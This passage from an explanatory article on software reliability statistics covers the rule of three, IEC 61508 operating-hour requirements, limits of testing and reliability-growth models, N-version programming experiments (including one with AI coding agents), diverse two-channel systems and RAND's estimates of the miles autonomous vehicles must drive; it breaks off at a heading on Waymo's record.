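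When the data contain no failures, the bound depends heavily on the choice of prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as uninformative. For the 167 patients, a uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives about 1.1%. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors of the same family can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero.

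They conclude that assessors should choose a prior that candidly reflects what they know, rather than a conservative one. For the contrast agent, they suggest an average risk equal to the old agent's, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution to these two judgements. After the 167 clean results, the upper bound on the risk is 0.11% and the average risk is 0.022%, about a seventh of the old agent's.

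The drop is surprisingly large, given how easily the old agent could have produced the same record. It comes from the curve, which can satisfy both judgements only by assigning a 50% chance to the risk being below about 1.4 in a billion. Neither judgement implies that. The advice to use real knowledge is sound, but a convenient curve can add a great deal of confidence that the assessor never expressed.

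### Operating hours under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies the rule of three to equipment with a long service history. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that run continuously, each level covers a tenfold range of dangerous failure rates. A manufacturer can argue that a component not developed to the standard is "proven in use" if it has run long enough without failure.

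The number of failure-free hours required depends on which end of the level's range of failure rates the claim has to meet. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the upper end, the highest rate the level permits. The standard's own table uses the lower end, according to Analog Devices' reproduction of the calculation for SIL 2, and so requires ten times as many hours.

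| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours to show the upper end, at 95% / 99% | Clean hours to show the lower end, at 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

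Ladkin's figures are enough to show that a complete safety function is within its limit. Analog Devices suggests that the other figures are stricter because a component is only part of a safety function and may be allowed only a tenth of the function's permitted failures. For systems that act on demand, Ladkin's figures at 95% confidence range from 30 failure-free demands at SIL 1 to 30,000 at SIL 4.

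The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the constant from 3.00 to 1.20. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour then takes 12 million hours without failure instead of 30 million, but a component exactly at the limit would pass three times in ten.

Even specialists can misstate these figures. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* states that nearly 500,000 failure-free hours give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. Those hours actually support 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours, and a system with exactly that rate has only a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 hours. With a flat prior over all failure rates, Littlewood and Wright's prediction formula gives about an 82% chance of lasting another 100,000 hours after 460,000 failure-free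 hours.

The standard officially sets numerical limits for safety functions as a whole and for random hardware failures, but none for software. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software inherits a reliability requirement from the function it helps perform, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated that software meets one. They also find the standard's guidance on service histories sparse and sometimes misleading. The standard recommends using service histories particularly for operating systems, which they consider close to the worst case for the method. A third edition with a rewritten annex is on the way, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

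## Why testing alone cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years on a single machine, to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence. Engineers could try to shorten this by testing many copies at once, counting the reliability gained by fixing bugs along the way, or running the tests faster than real time. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked through these options and found that none is enough for a flight control system. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year using Bayesian methods, and also examined what other kinds of evidence could add.

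It is infeasible to demonstrate ultra-high reliability before a system enters service by observing it as a black box, that is, by recording whether it fails without looking inside. Neither pair of researchers showed that engineers cannot build a system that reliable.

### Testing many copies

Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is

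10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

In a life test, engineers run n copies side by side, replace any that fail, and stop after r failures. On average this takes 10¹⁰ × r/n hours. The shortest version stops at the first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected length of test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Fault-tolerant computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely stretch to more than ten copies.

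The table is also too optimistic, because a single failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. Suppose engineers want to distinguish a system that meets the target from one that fails ten times as often, and they set the pass mark so that the good system passes 95% of the time. If they stop at the first failure, the bad system passes about 60% of the time. If they wait for the third, it passes only about 1% of the time, but the test takes three times as long, which is 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

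In *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, White asks for even more confidence, arguing that if the system may fail only once in a billion missions, the experiment should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of misleading its designers. Meeting this standard would require a thousand aircraft to fly continuously for more than 20,000 years. White instead calculates an upper bound on system failure from component failure rates and recovery times, which engineers can measure, but the method covers only hardware.

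### Taking credit for fixed bugs

When developers fix each bug they find, the program improves as testing continues. Engineers can fit a formula, called a reliability growth model, to the record of failures and fixes, and use it to estimate the latest version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch. If the formula extrapolates well, they can claim a lower failure rate than they have had time to observe.

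Butler and Finelli tried this on data from *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982), a report on experiments that Boeing ran for NASA. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) describes the procedure in a second round of the same work. Programmers wrote new programs for problems that an older, well-used program already solved. The experimenters fed random inputs to both and counted any disagreement as an error in the new program. They corrected each error as it appeared until they reached a stopping point, then put all the original bugs back and started again with new inputs. They did this 50 times for each program so that their estimates didn't depend on a single debugging history.

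In both rounds, each fix divided the failure rate by about the same factor, so the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line. *An experiment in software reliability* reports a similar pattern in a later NASA experiment with radar-tracking software.

For one of the programs, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first bug to 0.00077 at the sixth. Butler and Finelli's fitted line has each fix dividing it by about four. Their ten-hour target, at ten inputs a second, allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, so they extended the line until it got there:

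- The line first drops below the target at the 24th bug, so the developers have to remove 23.
- The 23rd bug causes a failure with probability 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Finding it takes 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs on average.
- At a tenth of a second per input, that is about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone.

The other five programs were no more encouraging.

| Program | Each fix divides the failure probability by about | Fixes needed | Years to find the last bug |
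|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 |
| B1 | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 |
| A2 | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 |
| B2 | 37 | 9 | 45,000 |
| A3 | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 |
| B3 | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 |

A growth model saves little time because the developers still have to wait for the last bug to cause a failure, and by then the program is only one fix away from its target. Without the model, the expected wait for a failure at exactly the target rate is 1.14 million years. The model can shorten this by at most the factor by which one fix lowers the failure rate. Although that factor is unusually large for B2, the wait is still 45,000 years.

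These figures also assume, optimistically, that the straight line continues far beyond the data. Most of A1's improvement came early. Between its third and sixth bugs, each fix reduced the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5, and at that pace A1 would need about 70 fixes instead of 23. Forecasting even one fix ahead was hard. Nagel and colleagues tried two methods of estimating the next failure rate, and the estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate 53% of the time with one method and 67% with the other.

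Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that users trigger most often tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, a fix eventually becomes as likely to make the program worse as better.

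According to Littlewood and Strigini, testing can give confidence that a fix has introduced no new bug only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failing.

### Slow systems and fast tests

Butler and Finelli do allow one exception. Let K be the number of inputs the system receives per hour in service, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted probability of failure over the mission and R the time it takes to test one input. The mission contains Kt inputs, so each may fail with probability of about P/(Kt), and the expected time to the first failure in testing is

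R × K × t / P.

A system that receives few inputs needs fewer test cases for the same mission target. If each test also takes only a moment, the testers can get through years of service in an afternoon. For the target of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, with a tenth of a second per test:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
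| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

In the bottom row, even a 95% claim from a failure-free test would take only about seven weeks. So testing can sometimes measure ultra-high reliability, if the system is slow and its tests are quick.

Flight control software doesn't qualify because it has to read its inputs at least ten times a second, and testers can't slow it down. Butler and Finelli doubt that many slower real-time systems qualify either. Designers tend to use all the computing power they have, so a system with more time between inputs usually does more work on each one, and R rises as K falls. Testers must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

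Testing can still take decades even when fast tests are combined with a growth model. For a system with one input a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and tests a thousand times faster than service, program A1 would need 17 fixes, and the last bug would take 42 years to find. Across the six programs, this time ranges from 19 to 66 years.

Butler and Finelli also reject running several separately written versions of a program together, because testers cannot show that the versions fail independently. Regulators are left with either relaxing the requirement until tests can reach it or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and Butler and Finelli find neither option "very appealing."

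### An even chance of doubling the record

Littlewood and Strigini start with a program that has run for t₀ hours without a failure and ask how likely it is to run for another t. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ and an assessor who brings no useful knowledge to the problem. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The assessor treats every value of λ as equally likely, so the prior is p(λ) = 1.
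2. If the rate is λ, the probability of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀).
3. Multiplying these and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, t₀e^(−λt₀).
4. At rate λ, the program survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 100 hours is 91%, and its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure, and to get a 99% chance, the assessor must observe 99 billion.

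The prior in the first step is odd, since λ has no upper limit and the total prior probability is infinite. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic. They chose it because the more usual way of representing ignorance produces a posterior that cannot be used for prediction when the record contains no failures.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of running for a further million hours without failing. They describe this prior belief with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. One curve that leads to the desired conclusion already puts the chance of surviving a million hours at 45.8% before the test, and another puts it at 49.9%. In both cases, the assessor's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior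 belief rather than the test.

The example depends on the gamma curves, which spread belief smoothly over many possible failure rates. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) therefore goes a little too far in treating the result as a hard mathematical limit that no cleverer form of testing can overcome. Suppose an assessor sees only two possibilities: a 10% chance that the program fails once in ten million hours, and a 90% chance that it fails once in a hundred. The initial chance of surviving a million hours is 9%. The less reliable program would almost never last 1,000 hours, so after a failure-free test of that length, the chance of surviving a million hours rises to 90%.

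If the bad program instead fails once in 100,000 hours, it would pass the test 99% of the time, and the chance of surviving a million hours stays at about 9%. A short test can be very informative if a program must be either excellent or obviously poor, but the test can't show that these are the only possibilities. The assessor has to establish that some other way, so Littlewood and Strigini's practical conclusion holds.

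### Process, past products and proof

Strong prior confidence in a program could come from the way its developers worked. Ladkin is sceptical, citing some of the best development projects on record, whose software still had between one fault per 25,000 lines of code and one per 4,000. These figures make it hard to presume that a large program has no faults, but they don't give its failure rate, which depends on how often the faults are triggered.

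Littlewood and Strigini put a number on process evidence. Suppose a development method has produced n systems and every one met its ultra-high target. If the assessor began with no idea how often the method succeeds, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system misses its target. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred takes 98 successes out of 98. Even this calculation is probably optimistic because it relies on someone having established that the earlier systems were ultra-reliable, and for most methods nobody has.

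The formula also assumes that the new project is like the old ones. An automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system (which passes the pilot's commands through a computer) are both flight software, but engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar they are or how much success with one should count towards the other. Improving a trusted product in small steps, each followed by long service, is a better basis for confidence. But in complex systems, a change to one part can disrupt another, and the old record then no longer applies.

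A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which seems to remove the need for statistics, but Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations. A proof can contain mistakes, and if it does, the assessor learns nothing about how bad the program is. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making a structure stronger than the calculation requires, but software has no clear equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of none where it did.

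An assessor can use the belief justified by a good development record as the prior for a test without failures, and will end up more confident than with either the record or the test alone. Littlewood and Strigini consider the gain modest, because the record justifies only a fairly weak prior and a feasible test cannot strengthen it much.

### Reliability without a demonstration

Some products containing complex software are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. As with airliners, the evidence of their reliability came only from long service.

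Butler and Finelli wrote that major disasters were almost certain to become more frequent unless design and verification methods changed a great deal. The airline safety record has not matched this prediction. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, attributes that record partly to the software standard, DO-178B, and also to thorough accident investigations, experienced companies and the slow pace of change in aircraft design.

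It is less clear why the standard should work. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the less critical level D, and they concern whether the program is correct. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should count as evidence of a lower failure rate, and finds that the question has received little attention.

Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that they don't need ultra-reliable software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry took this approach. Assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, and any greater reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

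### The argument twenty years on

Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper in 2011 and thought its basic message still held. Some requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for all the protection at Sizewell B, of which the software was only one part. Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence about its methods since the original paper. For example, tools for proving properties of programs had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

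Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some engineers defended DO-178B by arguing that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if the evidence gives only limited grounds for confidence, it is better to know this and decide openly what risk is acceptable. Other writers credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*, for example, puts the practical limit of random testing at about 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and Strigini said they never proposed such a number, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Systems range from reactor protection, which may need only a few lines of code, to air traffic control, which involves huge networks of interacting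 programs.

The biggest technical change was that computing became cheap. Butler and Finelli's flight control example needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ test inputs, on average, to produce one failure at the target rate. If a program were simple enough for an emulator to process an input in a microsecond, a thousand emulators could run them all in about four days. Their figure of 1.14 million years therefore applies only to tests run at real-time speed.

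Such a test would still have to reproduce the conditions of service. Flight control inputs arrive in long sequences, and the right response often depends on what came before, so testers can't draw 3.6 × 10¹⁴ separate inputs at random. They also need a trustworthy test oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct. Boeing's experimenters could use an older program for this, but a new kind of system may have no such predecessor. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle would miss the failures that matter, even a trillion clean results would not reduce that chance.

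## Whether redundant software versions can make up the difference

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by running ordinary components in parallel, and the same approach might make it possible to show that software is equally reliable without impossibly long tests. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program to the same specification. The system runs all the programs on every input, and a voter takes the majority answer.

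Redundancy is attractive because it could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a system has two programs, either of which is enough to keep it safe. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, and they fail independently, both fail together on one in a million. Testers can support each figure of one in a thousand with about 3,000 demands without a failure, whereas showing one in a million directly would take three million.

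### The arithmetic of voting

With three versions, the system fails when at least two of them do. If each version fails with probability p on a given input, independently of the others, the probability of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or about 3p² when p is small. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that run once a second and fail with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. The voted system fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ over the 3,600 runs in an hour, which counts as ultra-reliable. Five weeks of clean running would support the figure of 10⁻⁶ for each version at 95% confidence.

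If the three programs always failed on the same inputs, however, voting would achieve nothing, and the hourly figure would be 3.6 × 10⁻³, more than 300,000 times worse.

Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical hardware failures are independent, provided that the components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. Software has only design faults, so three copies of one program always fail together. Each version therefore has to come from different programmers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate the method, called this hope its "fundamental conjecture".

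Engineers were relying on redundant software versions by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. One advocate suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of the conjecture is by Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The programs had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

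The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the experimenters used a different set for each program to avoid filtering out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the programs' average probability of failure was 0.0007 per input. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of these inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, as the result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction.

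In their data, for example, one Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Californian programs failed on all the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

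In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages from the 1986 specification, and 48 passed the initial tests. Voting reduced failures in both experiments, but by far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The last row of the table is calculated from the published failure counts.

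| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed: expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed: observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one version | 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three versions voting | 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

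The average for the AI-written programs combines two very different groups. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three, 11,844 had no failures. The rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Voting removed all failures unless two programs in a set shared a fault, in which case it barely helped. Even a set with no failures in a million inputs can only be claimed, at 95% confidence, to have a failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per input.

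Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared failures in their own experiment. Using different AI models may help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that mixing models makes redundancy more effective, while changing the programming language or the prompt has much less effect.

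### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the 1986 experiment. They argued that its programs were casually written classroom work, that it had too little testing and too small a problem, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

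In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence in its latest study. The team had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

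The most persuasive part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson report that this study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence. Voting among three versions cut the average failure probability from 0.006 to 0.0002.

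The critics were right that the programs were small and written by students, but so were the programs in the critics' own experiments. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. They said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming that the versions fail independently, but they never said the technique was useless.

### Why separate teams fail together

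Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, use a mathematical model to explain how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagine a population of programmers who might have written the program. The difficulty of an input x is measured by θ(x), the proportion of these programmers whose programs would fail on it.

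Suppose that two programmers are picked at random and work separately. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input would be the square of the average failure probability. For separately developed versions, the probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a version fails on it. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real problem.

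For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, that one programmer in ten gets them wrong, and that everyone handles the rest correctly. Each program then fails with an average probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ we would expect if their failures were independent. Even though the programmers worked independently, a failure by one program is evidence that the input was tricky, so the other is more likely to fail too.

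Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they tried plausible patterns. In one, the average program fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but under their model it takes 17. If some inputs cause more than half of programs to fail, adding versions can make the system less reliable, because the majority is usually wrong on those inputs.

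These results are averages over many possible teams. A particular pair of programs may have no failures in common and so do better than independence predicts. Teams that use different methods may also find different inputs hard, which makes their programs less likely to fail together. To claim this benefit for a particular system, an assessor has to know how often its versions fail together.

### Measuring the overlap

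Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can measure it at the levels that matter. In a system of three voting versions, the system fails whenever any two versions fail together, so

P(versions 1 and 2 both fail) ≤ P(system fails),

and the same holds for the other pairs. If the system is to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must fail together less than once in a billion hours. Confirming this directly takes as long as testing the whole system, so redundancy has saved no time.

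A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose that each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and that testers run the system for 100 years without seeing two versions fail together. If they conclude that the versions fail independently, they will calculate a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But if the true rate of joint failures were 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times higher, they would still have a 92% chance of seeing none in 100 years.

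Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to reveal the overlap. With much better programs, the same experiment would probably have recorded no joint failures, and so could not have shown whether the programs failed independently. Experiments can therefore refute independence but cannot confirm it for ultra-reliable systems. Butler and Finelli add that a more complex model of joint failures would face the same problem, since testers could check it only on less reliable software.

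This limits what assessors can show, but redundancy may still be worth having. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, consider it an attractive way to build reliable systems, citing the good records of some aircraft controls and railway signals. But they agree that assessing the dependence between versions is essentially as hard as assessing the whole system.

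### A simple backup that may have no faults

The problem can be partly avoided if one of the two systems is simple enough. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this approach from the case of Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut the reactor down. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so a claim that it contained no faults would not be believable. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its design might be free of faults.

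Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe the channels by different kinds of probability. For the main channel they use its pfd, p_A. For the backup they use p_B, the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which a design fault would make it fail. The bound on the system's pfd follows in three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A fault-free backup never fails, so the main channel must fail and the backup must be imperfect.
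2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect backup would fail when the main channel does. The cautious assumption is that it always would.
3. The system's pfd is therefore at most the probability that the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

If the main channel has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 10⁻² chance that the backup is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying is valid because the backup either contains a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives. If the main channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but that does not change the known probability that the backup contains a fault. Hard demands can still make both channels fail together, but the second step already allows for the worst case.

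A backup with a pfd of 10⁻² would not justify the same claim. It fails on one demand in a hundred, and those demands could include all the ones on which the main channel fails. The system's pfd would then be 10⁻³, the same as the main channel's.

The resulting 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the backup is fault-free and the system never fails through a design fault, and a 1% chance that the system's pfd is as high as 10⁻³.

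### Linked doubts

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. The assessor can multiply the average values only if these beliefs are independent, and a single worry may affect both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, the main channel fails on a tenth of demands and the backup is certainly imperfect. If they didn't, neither channel has any faults. The averages are again 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the bound is now

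0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 10⁻³,

a hundred times higher than the simple product. In this case, the assessor can take no credit for the backup.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with such worries by adding a term. They let C be the probability of a fault common to both channels and assume that the system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average values when there is no common fault. For C they suggest 10⁻⁵, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for the channels, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. The method can greatly strengthen a modest claim, but it cannot reach 10⁻⁹ unless the assessor can justify an equally small value for C.

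Common faults do get past separate safeguards. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 made an emergency landing in Amsterdam because the tanks feeding some of its engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system did not pass on its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was working properly.

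Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* offers an alternative that allows for any link between the beliefs. An assessor might be 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This figure is far smaller than the one from the method with C, but it leaves a 15% doubt and no limit on how high the pfd might be if the doubt is justified.

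Burns and Littlewood argue that beliefs about the two channels can be independent when they rest on different kinds of evidence. They consider systems that must meet deadlines. Engineers measure how long the main channel takes and calculate the backup's worst-case time from a model. But Burns and Littlewood assume that the deadlines are right, which excludes an obvious fault that both channels could share, a wrong deadline.

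Even without linked doubts, p_B is hard to justify. The evidence may include analysis of the design, tests without failure and a formal proof, which can be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

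## How many miles an autonomous vehicle must drive

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, and nobody requires them to meet aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, which is less than one failure in a billion hours. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average speed of 25 miles an hour, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 270 times the aviation limit. Even at that rate, deaths are so rare that test driving is a slow way to find out whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver.

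### RAND's three questions

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long it would take to demonstrate an autonomous vehicle's reliability by test driving. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year.

They first asked how far the cars must go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Treating each mile as a trial, the rule of three gives

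2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles,

or 12.5 years for the fleet.

The second question was how far the cars must go to measure their death rate to within 20%, assuming it is close to the human rate. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of the count, so the calculation takes three steps:

1. If x people die, the 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96√x either side of x.
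2. As a fraction of x, that margin is 1.96/√x. Setting it to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.
3. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 96 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

The third question was how many miles of driving it would take to show that cars that actually cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers are safer. Kalra and Paddock first calculate about 5 billion miles. Over that distance the cars would cause 43 deaths on average, which is also the threshold for passing, so they would fail the test by chance about half the time (a statistical power of 50%). Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the cars cause only 5% fewer deaths, it takes 215 billion miles.

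| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than human, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

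The figures in the billions apply to cars that are about as safe as human drivers or slightly safer. The formula behind the bottom row relies on an approximation that needs about 30 expected events, so it is inaccurate for much safer cars. For cars that cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required even with no deaths. An exact Poisson calculation gives 578 million. For cars that cause 95% fewer deaths, 275 million miles is enough, because they have an 86% chance of covering that distance without a death.

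Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. Miles accumulate much faster after release. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in only about six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test".

### Waymo's record

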